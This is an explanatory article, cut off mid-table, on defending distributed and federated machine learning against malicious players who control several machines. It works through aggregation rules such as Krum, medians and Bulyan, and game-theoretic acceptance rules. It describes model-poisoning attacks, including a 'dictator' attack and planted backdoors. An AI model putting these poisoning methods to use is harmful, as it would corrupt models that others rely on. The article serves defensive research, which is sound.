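# Malicious players who control several machines in distributed learning

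## Distributed learning and the player who holds several machines

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer processes a share of the data and reports a result, and a rule combines the reports into a single change to the model. Engineers use this method when the data or the model is too big for one computer, or when the data belongs to people who will not hand it over. The method depends on the reports being correct. A player who wants to spoil the model, or make it serve a private purpose, can send wrong reports, and may control several of the computers and make them act together. Researchers disagree about how to design a learning scheme for that case, partly because they disagree about who the player is.

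### One round of training

Distributed learning usually involves a central computer, the parameter server, and n others that do the calculations. Researchers call these others workers, clients or nodes, but here we call them all machines. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them to reduce the model's errors.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the round in its standard form. The server sends the current parameters, x(t), to every machine. Each machine draws a sample of data and works out a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that shows how the error changes as that parameter changes. The machines send their gradients back. The server feeds all n reports into an aggregation rule F and takes a step against the result:

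x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here Vᵢ is the report of machine i, and γ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step, after which the next round begins. F is usually the average of the reports. Honest machines work on different samples, so their reports scatter around the true gradient, and averaging cancels much of the scatter. If a machine sends nothing, the server in this model counts its report as zero, which still affects the average.

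Federated learning trains a model on the devices of the people who own the data, instead of in a data centre, and the data stays on those devices. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) describes the version that Google researchers proposed and tested on the company's phone keyboard. An outsider can reprogram a phone far more easily than a server in a locked building. Each phone also holds little data and has a slow connection, and its owner's data may not resemble anyone else's, so two correct reports may differ a good deal.

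In peer-to-peer learning there is no server. Each machine exchanges results with its neighbours and combines them itself. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, reserve the word "decentralized" for this arrangement and warn that other authors use it interchangeably with "distributed". Here a malicious machine can also send different values to different neighbours.

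Anyone who registers can join a permissionless network, and nobody checks who they are. *BEAS* (2022), a design for federated learning over a blockchain (a ledger that the participants keep jointly), allows for an adversary who invents identities to collect a majority of the stake, the deposit that gives a participant its influence. But the design assumes that this adversary controls at most f of the N clients, with 2f + 2 < N. In an open network, it is hard to know whether one player controls more clients than that.

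### Machines, players and a worked example

A machine is one computer that takes part in training and reports a result. A player is a decision-maker with goals, who may hold one machine or a thousand. The player might be a firm with a rack of servers, an intruder who has taken over other people's phones, or one person who has signed up under many names (a Sybil attack). A coalition is any set of players, or of one player's machines, whose reports are chosen jointly. The server receives only the machines' reports, which don't show whether seven machines belong to seven players or to four.

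For example, a model with a single parameter might be trained on seven machines. Five are honest and report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and one player controls the other two. If those two were also honest, their reports would be near 1, and so would the average of all seven. The player instead wants an average of −1, which would move the parameter as far as the honest machines would have, but in the wrong direction. For seven reports to average −1, they must add up to −7. The honest five add up to 5, so the player's two must add up to −12, which the player can achieve by reporting −6 from each.

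A player with only one machine, facing six honest machines whose reports average 1, could get the same result by sending −13. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if the rule multiplies each report by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the products, a player who controls a single machine can make the outcome any vector they choose. But Yang and colleagues point out that in a large system the required report is also very large, which makes it easy to notice.

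If the server uses the median instead, it sorts the seven reports and takes the fourth. With two reports of −6, the order is −6, −6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, and the median is 0.9. The median of the five honest reports alone is 1.0. Sending −600 or 0.85 from both machines would have the same effect as sending −6, because the median depends on which side of the middle a report falls, not on how far out it lies. High reports can raise the median to at most 1.1, so a player with two machines can only move it within the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

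If the player also controls the machine that would have reported 1.2, three low reports can pull the median down to 0.8, the lowest remaining honest report, but no lower. With a fourth machine, the player can set the median to any value, because four equal reports out of seven always include the middle one, whatever the three honest machines send.

In that last case, if each honest machine has its own owner, the honest players outnumber the malicious one three to one and still lose. An "honest majority" in this field means a majority of machines, not of players.

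### Byzantine machines and the breakdown point

Computer scientists call a machine that may report anything at all, through fault or malice, a Byzantine machine. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, while some of them are traitors. Leslie Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle had shown how much attention a story attracts. He first made the generals Albanian, thinking that Albania was so closed that no Albanian would be around to object, but changed this after his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

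One way to compare aggregation rules is by their breakdown point, the share of Byzantine machines at which a rule's error becomes unbounded. A single Byzantine machine is enough to break the average, so its breakdown point is one seventh in the example and close to zero in a system with thousands of machines. Breaking the median takes four of the seven machines, or about half the machines in a large system. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median of n numbers stays between values that honest machines reported as long as n > 2f, where f is the largest number of Byzantine machines that a scheme has to withstand. Chen and colleagues extend a similar property to vectors with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a primer on the field, lists the breakdown point among three basic concepts for judging a scheme.

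Below the breakdown point the error is bounded, but that bound may not be small, and the player with two machines did shift the median. The figure of one half also assumes a server that everyone can trust. The generals have no such server, so a traitor can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

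### Why the literature assumes one adversary

The example assumed that one player chose both reports of −6. Theorists usually assume the same of all f Byzantine machines, and they assume that the player is very well informed. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine machines know the aggregation rule and every other machine's report, and they can work together. Chen and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who chooses which machines to control, may choose different ones each round, and knows all the data, all the programs and the random numbers that the server draws. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, sketch a system with seven workers, three of them Byzantine, and describe the Byzantine machines as "a single adversarial entity" with a covert network of its own. The convention remains in use in *Resilient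 Federated Chain* (2026), a blockchain-based scheme whose threat model has one adversary who controls a subset of the clients and knows the model, the learning rate and the aggregation rule.

A proof that a rule withstands every possible set of f reports covers the set that one clever player would choose. It also covers every weaker case, including broken machines that report noise, strangers who attack independently, and allies who only partly follow their plan. The designer therefore doesn't need to know who owns which machines.

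Lamport and colleagues already used the idea of one player controlling several machines in a 1982 proof. They first argue that three generals cannot reach agreement if one of them is a traitor. If a method let 3m generals reach agreement despite m traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of m generals. With one traitor among the three, at most m of the 3m parts would be played by a traitor, so the three would reach agreement, which contradicts the first result. Therefore no such method exists. The argument works because the method must handle any m traitors, including m traitors controlled by one player.

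Leaving coordination out would be a mistake, because some rules withstand one Byzantine machine but fail against two. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a rule that chooses the report with the smallest total squared distance to the others. One malicious machine can send a report so remote that it pulls the centre of all the reports away from the honest ones. A second then reports that new centre, and the rule selects it.

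The assumption that the adversary sees everything is more realistic than it sounds, at least when the server averages or adds the participants' reports. Anyone who knows the learning rate can subtract the new parameters from the old ones and divide by that rate to recover the combined report of the last round. Alipour and Amiri (2025) use this in an attack described in *Power to the Clients*. Their attacker, which they call a dictator, knows nothing about the other participants' data. Each round, it works out what the others contributed in the previous round and subtracts that from its own report, so the model develops as if the attacker had trained it alone.

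### When an alliance is not one player

Several players can act as one if they want the same outcome, share what they know so that they can coordinate their reports, and can transfer gains among themselves. Transfers matter because the best plan for the group may be bad for one member, who will go along with it only for a share of the gains. When all three conditions hold, it makes no difference to the server or the designer whether the machines belong to one player or several.

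Malicious players who don't share a goal can undermine one another. If the two malicious machines in the example belong to different players, one who wants a low result and sends −6 and one who wants a high result and sends 6, the median is 1.0, exactly what the five honest machines would have produced without them. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) shows a similar conflict in experiments with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on cue. Attackers who planted their own backdoors without colluding interfered with one another, whether they used the same method or different ones.

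Alipour and Amiri split a set of handwritten digits among five participants, two digits each, and had all five act as dictators. Each subtracted the contributions of the other four, so together they subtracted every contribution four times. This reversed the direction of training, and the model's error grew on everyone's data.

Two participants could dictate jointly, but on a harder task with small colour photographs they reached only about 35 and 43 per cent accuracy on their own data, while each would have reached 65 per cent or more as sole dictator. This gap gives each partner a motive to defect, and Alipour and Amiri describe a way to do it. One partner secretly keeps a copy of the model as it would be if that partner had trained alone, adds up the differences between this copy and the joint model, and at a chosen moment sends the total as its report. In their run with the digits, the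 betrayal came at round 10, and the model immediately lost its performance on the deceived partner's data. They conclude that such cooperation is "inherently unstable".

That is a strong phrase for what the experiment tested. The server simply adds up the reports, and a lone dictator failed when the server capped the size of each one. The defection was also programmed, so no participant chose to betray another. The result establishes that a partner can gain by defecting under a weak rule. It does not establish how often real attackers would defect, or whether they could gain by it under a better rule.

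Treating all the attackers as a single adversary still gives an upper limit on what they can do. An alliance can do nothing that one owner of the same machines could not, so a scheme that is safe against the owner is safe against the alliance. But a scheme that survives quarrelling partners might still fail against a single owner. The same boundary appears in cryptography, where Canetti and Vald (2012), in *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, find that one central adversary is adequate for proving that a protocol keeps inputs secret and outputs correct under coordinated attack, but inadequate where security depends on limiting what separate adversaries can tell each other. A designer who hopes to set attackers against one another, or who wants a rule that no coalition would gain by breaking, has to model the players separately.

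### Four views and four questions

Researchers have taken four approaches to the player with several machines. Some assume that up to f machines behave as harmfully as possible and look for an aggregation rule that still works. Others assume a rational attacker, who weighs the damage done against the rewards for taking part, and they set the rewards to account for this. Some game theorists treat every participant as strategic, rather than dividing them into honest and malicious, and look for rules under which no one gains by misreporting. Other designers check the submitted work, regardless of who did it.

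The papers differ on four questions: how many machines one player can gain control of, what coordination adds beyond the number of machines, whether a server can tell a malicious report from an honest one computed on unusual data, and whether a malicious player responds to rewards at all.

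## The worst-case view: one adversary that may do anything

Designers who take the worst-case view assume only that the attacker controls at most f of the n machines. They assume nothing about its goals, knowledge or methods, because a defender can't observe these in advance and the attacker can change them at will. A scheme that is safe only against poor attackers, or only against greedy ones, or only against those who don't know the aggregation rule, fails against a different kind of attacker. A proof that covers anything those f machines might report still holds after someone invents a new attack, and it lets the designer publish the rule and the code.

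State machine replication was already a general remedy for Byzantine machines. Several machines go through the same steps and agree on each result. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this suits training badly. If all the machines compute a gradient from the same data, they no longer share out the work, which was the reason for using many machines. If they only vote on an update that one of them proposes, they can't tell whether the proposer computed it from real data. The defence therefore has to be in the aggregation rule.

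### Why no weighted sum is safe

One Byzantine machine is enough to defeat the average, or any other weighted sum of the reports, and the proof by Blanchard and colleagues takes only a few lines. Write the rule as

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where none of the weights λ is zero. Suppose that machine n is malicious and wants the result to be some vector U. It reports

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

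When the server multiplies this report by λₙ, it gets U minus the other machines' contributions. When it then adds those contributions, they cancel, and F equals U. In the earlier example, this formula gives a report of 7 × (−1 − 6/7) = −13.

The server could defeat this by setting λₙ to zero, but it would have to know which machine to exclude. Averaging a random selection of the reports doesn't help, as Chen and colleagues point out, because their attacker knows the random numbers the server draws. A safe rule has to weight each report according to the values of the others.

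### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues call such a rule Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions whatever the f malicious machines send. First, its output must, on average, point roughly the same way as the true gradient g, so that a step in the opposite direction still reduces the model's error. Formally, the scalar product of the average output with g must be at least (1 − sin θ)‖g‖², for some angle θ below 90 degrees. Second, the size of the output must stay under limits that depend only on how much honest reports vary.

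A server could achieve this by examining every group of n − f reports and trusting the group that lies closest together, but the number of groups grows exponentially with n. Blanchard and colleagues propose a cheaper rule, Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server carries it out in three steps:

1. For each report, compute the squared distance to every other report.
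2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the report's score, and the reports that count towards it are its neighbours.
3. Output the report with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one from the machine with the lowest number.

In the example with seven machines, f is 2, so each score adds up three squared distances. The honest reports of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 score 0.06 each, and those of 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14. Each malicious −6 scores about 94, even though the other −6 is at distance zero. Krum therefore outputs one of the three middle reports. The player can do better by sending 0.8 from both machines. These two reports and the honest 0.8 then score 0.01 each, so Krum outputs 0.8, while the median would be 0.9.

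Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is resilient if 2f + 2 < n and the honest reports agree closely enough. At most f of a report's n − f − 2 neighbours are malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the inequality makes this at least one. If Krum selects a malicious report, its score is no higher than that of any honest report, so it can't be far from its honest neighbours. Malicious neighbours can raise an honest report's score only to a limited extent, because Krum leaves f + 1 other reports out of that score, at least one of these is honest, and every neighbour is at least as near as that one. The distances between honest reports therefore limit how far a malicious choice can be from the true gradient.

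The requirement that honest reports agree is demanding. If σ is the typical noise in one entry of a report, and d the number of entries, the theorem needs η√d · σ < ‖g‖, where

η² = 2 × ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) )

For n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.3, so the noise has to be less than about 1/7.3 of the gradient. The five honest reports in the example have a standard deviation of 0.14 around a mean of 1, which is slightly too much. Krum still gave a sensible answer, as it can when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

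Machines can halve the noise by averaging over four times as many samples. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches its end, and the noise need not shrink with it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that training reaches a region where the gradient is no larger than η√d · σ. Inside that region, malicious machines can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

Earlier work left open whether the limit on f could be higher. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises it by leaving f distant reports out of each score instead of f + 1. With this single change, the rule tolerates any f below n/2, the most any rule can tolerate.

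### Medians, trimming and batches

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study two rules that treat each entry of the reports separately. One of them, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of the first entries across all reports, then the median of the second entries, and so on. Each entry is protected as it would be by an ordinary median, but the combined result may not match any single report.

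For each entry, the trimmed mean discards a share β of the values from the top and the same share from the bottom, then averages the rest. β must be at least the malicious share, or an extreme value may survive, and below one half, or nothing remains to average. In the seven-machine example, cutting two values from each end removes both reports of −6 and the honest 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining values, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, average 0.9.

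Chen and colleagues treat each report as a whole. Their server divides the reports into k batches, averages each batch and takes the geometric median of the k averages. One malicious machine can spoil the average of its batch, so k must exceed 2f to keep the spoiled batches below half. Fewer, larger batches average out more of the noise in the honest reports, but the malicious machines can spoil a larger share of them. With one batch the rule is the plain average, and with n batches it is the geometric median of the reports. Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n, where ε is any small fixed number.

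Their proof holds even if the attacker controls different machines in every round. A server couldn't stop such an attacker by banning suspicious machines, because the attacker could already have moved to others. Nor could it rely on past behavior, since a machine that had sent correct reports for a thousand rounds could send false ones in the next. The geometric median of means uses only the current round's reports. Chen and colleagues do place one limit on the attacker, who can't alter the data stored on a machine. A machine therefore sends correct reports again once the attacker gives it up. They add that the method also tolerates altered data if this affects no more than f different machines over the whole of training.

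### How much error is unavoidable

A server that ignored all reports and always returned zero would be immune to attack, as Yin and colleagues remark, and would learn nothing. They therefore ask how accurate a robust method can be. In their setting, each of n machines holds s data points from the same source, and a share α of the machines is malicious. For strongly convex problems, whose error surface is a single bowl, they show that no algorithm can have an error of lower order than

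α/√s + 1/√(ns)

where "order" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

One honest machine, learning from s points, has a typical error of 1/√s. The malicious machines can shift the result by an amount proportional to that error and to their share α, which gives the term α/√s. The other term, 1/√(ns), is the ordinary statistical error from having ns data points in total, and it would remain even if every machine were honest. Adding machines reduces this ordinary error, but if the malicious share stays the same, only more data on each machine reduces α/√s.

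Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean attains this rate. The coordinate-wise median has an additional error of 1/s, because the median of skewed data differs from its mean, and the difference shrinks only as each machine averages over more points. The method of Chen and colleagues has √α in place of α, which makes the attacker's term about three times as large when a tenth of the machines are malicious.

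For the same total amount of data, these rates give smaller errors when fewer machines hold more points each. Suppose 100 machines hold 10,000 points each and a tenth of them are malicious. The attacker's term and the ordinary error are then both 0.001. If the same million points are spread over 10,000 phones with 100 points each, and a tenth of the phones are malicious, the ordinary error is still 0.001, but the attacker's term and the median's extra error both rise to 0.01. The rates omit constants, so these numbers show proportions, not actual errors. Yin and colleagues also leave the number of parameters out of these summary rates, and say that the dependence on it in their full results may not be optimal.

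*Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) measures robustness without assumptions about where the data comes from. Its robustness coefficient, κ*, is the largest ratio, over all possible reports, of the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest reports to the variance of the honest reports. For every rule, κ* is at least f/(n − 2f).

An example with seven machines shows why. Suppose f is 2, five machines report 0 and two report 1. If the five are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so any robust rule has to output 0. But two of the five might be malicious, and both machines that report 1 might be honest. Then the honest average is 0.4 and the honest variance is 0.24. The server receives the same seven reports, so it still outputs 0. The squared error is 0.16, or two thirds of the variance, as the formula gives. Even an ideal rule can't avoid this error, which is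 larger when honest machines differ more.

Krum does considerably worse than the minimum because it outputs a single report. MultiKrum, a variant, averages the m reports with the lowest scores. With 100 machines, ten of them malicious, no rule can have a coefficient below 0.125. By the formulas in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Krum's coefficient lies between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 if it averages 90 reports. For Krum, this upper limit is only slightly better than the one proved in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), with a constant of about 5.8 instead of 6. *Byzantine Machine Learning* presents its proof for MultiKrum as the first, although *Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had proved a different kind of limit for an adapted version four years earlier.

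### Convergence to a bad model

All these results concern how close the output is to the honest average, or whether training converges. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, object that training can converge to a useless model, especially if the model has many parameters.

Krum measures distance across all the parameters. In a model with a million parameters, small random differences in each one add up to a large distance between honest reports. If the noise per parameter is 0.01, an honest report lies about 10 from the true gradient, since √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. A malicious machine can therefore report the true gradient in every parameter but one, and be wrong by 10 in that one. Its report is then as close to the honest reports as they are to one another, although its error in that parameter is a thousand times the normal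 noise.

Krum's convergence theorem doesn't rule out this attack. It guarantees that training reaches a place where the error surface is almost flat, but a neural network's error surface has many such places, and the model performs badly at some of them. An attacker who pushes the same parameter in every round can steer training towards a bad one.

The coordinate-wise median would prevent a large error in a single parameter, but it still lets the attacker shift every parameter a little, within the range of the honest values, and a million small shifts can add up to a large one. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault therefore combine the two kinds of rule in Bulyan. The server first applies Krum, or a similar rule, repeatedly, each time moving the chosen report to a selected set. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages only the values closest to it. A report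 that is wildly wrong in one parameter may pass the selection, but its value for that parameter will be too far from the median to be included in the average. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this cuts the attacker's leeway on each parameter to the order of 1/√d.

Bulyan needs more honest machines than Krum. Its repeated selection must not run out of honest reports, and the selected set must still have an honest majority when the server takes the medians. Together, these conditions require n ≥ 4f + 3. With 100 machines, Krum tolerates up to 48 malicious ones and Bulyan up to 24.

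El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested Bulyan with 39 machines, nine of them malicious, the most that the inequality allows. On images of handwritten digits and on small photographs, their attack made the older rules produce ineffective models. With Bulyan, training went about as well as if the server had used only honest gradients, although it needed larger batches of data.

Two other papers are relevant to the objection. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers an attacker who can spoil some entries of many reports, instead of whole reports from a few machines. Every report may then contain a bad entry, so no rule that outputs one of the reports, such as Krum, can be safe. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) studies a scheme in which machines report only whether each parameter should go up or down, and the majority decides. An attacker therefore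 cannot send a huge value, but the paper still lists very large models among its limitations and cites proofs that they are hard to secure under any scheme of this kind. Bulyan reduces the problem of high dimension but does not remove it.

### When the attacker holds the server

None of these rules helps if the attacker controls the server that runs them. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and suggest replicating it so that training doesn't depend on a single computer. El Mhamdi and colleagues discuss several ways to do this.

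With state machine replication, all the honest servers apply the same updates in the same order, so their copies of the model stay identical and a majority vote rejects a false copy. Replicating servers wastes less work than replicating the machines that compute gradients, because a server does little work. But the standard protocols that El Mhamdi and colleagues consider require messages to arrive within a known time and several machines to compute gradients from the same batch of data.

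Another option is to let the servers' copies of the model drift apart slightly. Each machine then collects the model from a majority of the servers and takes the median of the copies, just as the servers take a robust combination of the gradients. A malicious server can shift the result only within the range of the honest copies, as long as honest servers form a majority of those that reply. This increases traffic, because every machine has to download several copies of the model in each round. LiuBei, the system that El Mhamdi and colleagues built, avoids some of this traffic by letting machines filter out bad replies without contacting all the servers and letting servers work independently for part of the training.

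*Garfield* (2020) is a software library that provides these defences for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common tools for building models. It supports a single trusted server, replicated servers, or a peer-to-peer network with no servers. Programs written with either tool can keep their existing interfaces.

Replication protects against a player who takes over some of the servers. But if one company runs all of them with the same passwords, the company controls every copy, and so does any intruder who steals the passwords.

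### How recent rules perform

Proofs give limits on error, but engineers also want to know how accurate the finished model is. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) compare their own rule with the older ones on two sets of images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes. The models have between one and two million parameters.

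ProDiGy scores each report on how close it is to the others, as Krum does, but also lowers the score of reports that are suspiciously similar to their nearest neighbours. It drops the f reports with the lowest scores and takes a weighted average of the rest. To make the comparison demanding, Ergisi and colleagues strengthened the older rules by first applying a step from *Fixing by Mixing*, which replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports nearest to it.

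The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten machines, three of them malicious. Every machine has the same kind of data. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among five attacks. Centred clipping limits how far any one report can pull the result from the previous round's.

| Rule | Nobody attacks | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.1 | 10.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85.2 | 80.6 |
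| Trimmed mean | 85.0 | 80.6 |
| Geometric median | 85.0 | 80.8 |
| Krum | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| Centred clipping | 84.8 | 37.8 |
| ProDiGy | 85.0 | 80.1 |

Most of the defences lost about five points in the worst case, and the newest did no better than the median. This result depended on two features of the training. Each machine took ten training steps before it reported, and it reported a running average of its recent results, known as momentum, instead of only the latest. Without either feature, the median's accuracy under one attack, which hides a small error within the honest noise, fell from 80.6 per cent to 10, while ProDiGy still reached 77.4. The dependence on momentum fits the theory of Blanchard and colleagues, in which noisier honest reports give the attacker more freedom.

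With very unequal data on the machines, the worst case fell to 46.7 per cent for ProDiGy and to between 11 and 25 per cent for the other defences. On FEMNIST, with 30 malicious machines out of 100, ProDiGy stayed above 79 per cent under all five attacks. Its lowest result came when the malicious machines reversed their gradients, but plain averaging reached 87 per cent under the same attack. A defence can discard honest reports by mistake, and against a weak attack this may do more harm than the attack itself.

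These tests don't establish robustness against every possible attack, as the worst-case view requires. Ergisi and colleagues leave a proof of ProDiGy's robustness to future work, so their results cover five known attacks and provide little evidence about others. They repeated the FEMNIST tests with three random seeds but report no repeats for the CIFAR-10 figures in the table, where differences of less than a point between rules mean little. The 2026 work on MultiKrum in *Byzantine Machine Learning* has proofs that cover any attack, but its experiments examine how tight one of its bounds is rather than how accurate a trained model is.

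### The recommended design and its price

A designer who accepts the worst-case view would first choose f, then use more than 2f machines for most rules, or at least 4f + 3 for Bulyan. The machines should use large batches or momentum to reduce the noise in their reports. The server should combine many reports with a trimmed mean, MultiKrum or Bulyan instead of selecting one. If an attacker might compromise the server, the designer should replicate it as well.

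One drawback of guarding against the worst case is the extra computing time. Averaging takes one pass over the n reports, while Krum compares every pair. With 100 machines, Krum makes 4,950 comparisons, each across all the parameters, which is roughly fifty times the work of averaging. Bulyan repeats Krum's selection, and ProDiGy also compares every pair. The median and the trimmed mean avoid these comparisons, but they lose this advantage if the server adds the mixing step from *Fixing by Mixing*.

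One reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, complained mainly about the loss of accuracy. The reviewer wrote that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" when no machine is Byzantine, and becomes worthwhile only once a third of the machines are malicious. Another reviewer pointed out that one experiment on the accuracy lost to resilience stopped after 500 rounds, an early stage of training, and that the data sets were too small to need distributed learning. Some loss is expected, though, because Krum uses one report and discards the rest, while the average of 100 honest reports has a tenth of the noise of a single report.

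Rules that combine many reports have largely removed this loss where the machines hold similar data. In tests on such data by Ergisi and colleagues, no defence in the table was more than 0.3 points below the plain average when nobody attacked. With momentum and unequal data, again without an attack, ProDiGy reached 66.2 per cent and the plain average 69.9. The median and the trimmed mean, with the mixing step, reached about 77.

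Choosing a larger f weakens the guarantee. For 100 machines, raising f from 10 to 30 raises the lowest possible robustness coefficient from 0.125 to 0.75, and the proven upper limit for MultiKrum from 2.6 to 7.8. But a designer who sets f too low has no guarantee at all. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating f from the record of past failures, which makes sense for broken hardware but not for a player who can register more machines after reading the estimate.

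## The rational-adversary view: an attacker who also wants to be paid

Every worst-case design needs a limit on the share of malicious machines, but nobody can enforce one in a permissionless network. Once malicious machines are in the majority, the server can detect that the reports differ but can't determine which group is honest. A server designed for the worst case then has to discard the round, which is what a player trying to stop the training wants.

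Open networks, though, usually pay for work, and only for reports that the server accepts. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024), in *Game of Coding*, argue that an attacker therefore has reason to keep the system running, since a rejected report earns nothing and doesn't affect the result. One of their examples is a program that relies on outside agents for a market price. An agent who reports a wrong but believable price could collect the fee and also trade on the false price, while an agent who reports an absurd price loses both opportunities.

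A rational attacker maximises a stated utility, here a mixture of damage and reward, whereas a worst-case attacker would give up any reward to do harm. If attackers are rational, a scheme may keep working without an honest majority, because the attackers also lose when it stops.

In 2018, before the game of coding, Rui Zhang and Quanyan Zhu modelled the training of distributed support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible margin, as a game between a learner and an attacker who wants the trained classifier to misclassify data. The game of coding adds payment for accepted work, which gives the two players a common interest.

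Its name comes from coding theory, the study of how to add redundancy to data so that a receiver can recover it after errors. The simplest code is repetition, in which several machines do the same calculation and the server compares their answers. Repetition can correct errors only if the honest machines outnumber the malicious ones. Codes that add less redundancy need a wider margin. A Reed–Solomon code that carries K pieces of data needs at least K more honest machines than malicious ones.

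The server in this setting is usually a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026), a tutorial on the approach, reports that a blockchain has about as much net computing power as a desktop computer, because so much effort goes into keeping its copies in agreement. It therefore has to send heavy calculations to outside machines. Cryptographic proofs and dispute procedures can check such work, but according to the tutorial, both handle approximate arithmetic badly.

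### The acceptance rule

Suppose the server wants a single number, such as one entry of a gradient. Each honest machine reports that number plus a random error between −Δ and Δ, which might come from rounding or sampling. The malicious machines know the true number and can report anything. The server then takes two steps:

1. It accepts the round only if the largest report minus the smallest is at most ηΔ. The server chooses the threshold η, which has nothing to do with the η in Krum's condition.
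2. If it accepts, its estimate is the midpoint between the largest and the smallest report. If it rejects, it has no estimate and pays nobody.

Two honest reports can differ by as much as 2Δ, so η has to be at least 2. Otherwise the server would sometimes reject a round in which every machine was honest.

In the earlier example with seven machines, a player who controlled four of them could set the median to any value. Suppose the three honest machines report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, Δ is 0.2, and η is 2. All seven reports must now fit within a range of 0.4. If the player sends −6 from its four machines, the server rejects the round. The lowest report the server will accept is 0.7, which moves the midpoint only to 0.9.

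Whatever the attacker's motives, the estimate in an accepted round is within (η/2 + 1)Δ of the truth, even if only one machine is honest and the attacker controls a thousand. The estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest reports. Every honest report lies between these two, so it is at most ηΔ/2 from the estimate, and it is at most Δ from the truth. The attacker's motives do affect how often the server gets an estimate.

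### Two utilities and the first move

The outcome has two measures, the probability of acceptance (PA) and the mean squared error of the accepted estimates (MSE). The server does better when PA is high and MSE is low, while the attacker does better when both are high. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues assume little else about the two utilities.

Anyone can read a smart contract's code, so the attacker knows η before it chooses its reports. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The server works out the attacker's best response to each possible threshold, then picks the threshold that leaves the server best off. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the server assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the server.

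The attacker can draw its reports from any probability distribution. For a given threshold η and acceptance probability α, some distribution causes the greatest error, which Akbari Nodehi and colleagues call c_η(α). A rational attacker always chooses a point on the curve of c_η(α) against α, because anywhere else it could cause more error without being paid less often. The curve depends on the threshold and the honest machines' errors, but not on either side's utility. The server can therefore calculate the curve for each threshold first, then find the attacker's preferred point on each curve and compare those points, without searching every distribution.

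### A worked example

The tutorial's first example has two machines, one honest and one malicious. The honest machine's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so Δ is 1. The attacker maximises log MSE + ¾ log PA, which is equivalent to maximising MSE × PA^¾. The server maximises 25 PA − MSE.

Suppose the server sets the strictest threshold, η = 2. The attacker's best response is to report a number that is 2.26 away from the truth, say 2.26 above it. The server accepts only if the honest report is within 2 of this number, so the honest error must be at least 0.26. The interval from 0.26 to 1 has length 0.74, out of a total of 2, so the server accepts with probability 0.37.

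In the rounds that the server accepts, the midpoint is too high by at least (2.26 + 0.26)/2 = 1.26 and at most (2.26 + 1)/2 = 1.63. These errors spread evenly over an interval of width 0.37 around 1.445. The mean squared error is the square of the average plus the variance:

1.445² + 0.37²/12 = 2.10

The attacker has no reason to move from a distance of 2.26, where its product MSE × PA^¾ is 1.00. At a distance of 2 it would be accepted half the time, but the error would fall to 1.58 and the product to 0.94. At 2.5 the error would rise to 2.65, but acceptance would fall to 0.25 and the product would again be 0.94.

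For other thresholds the same reasoning gives a formula. To get through with probability α, the attacker reports a number η + 1 − 2α from the truth, which causes an error of

(η + 2 − 3α)²/4 + α²/12

At thresholds below about 2.7, an attacker who wants a high acceptance probability can do slightly better by switching at random between two distances, but that doesn't affect this example. The table gives the attacker's best response to four thresholds. The tutorial reports the outcomes for thresholds of 2 and 6.75, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

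| Threshold η | Attacker's distance from the truth | Acceptance probability | Mean squared error | Server's utility |
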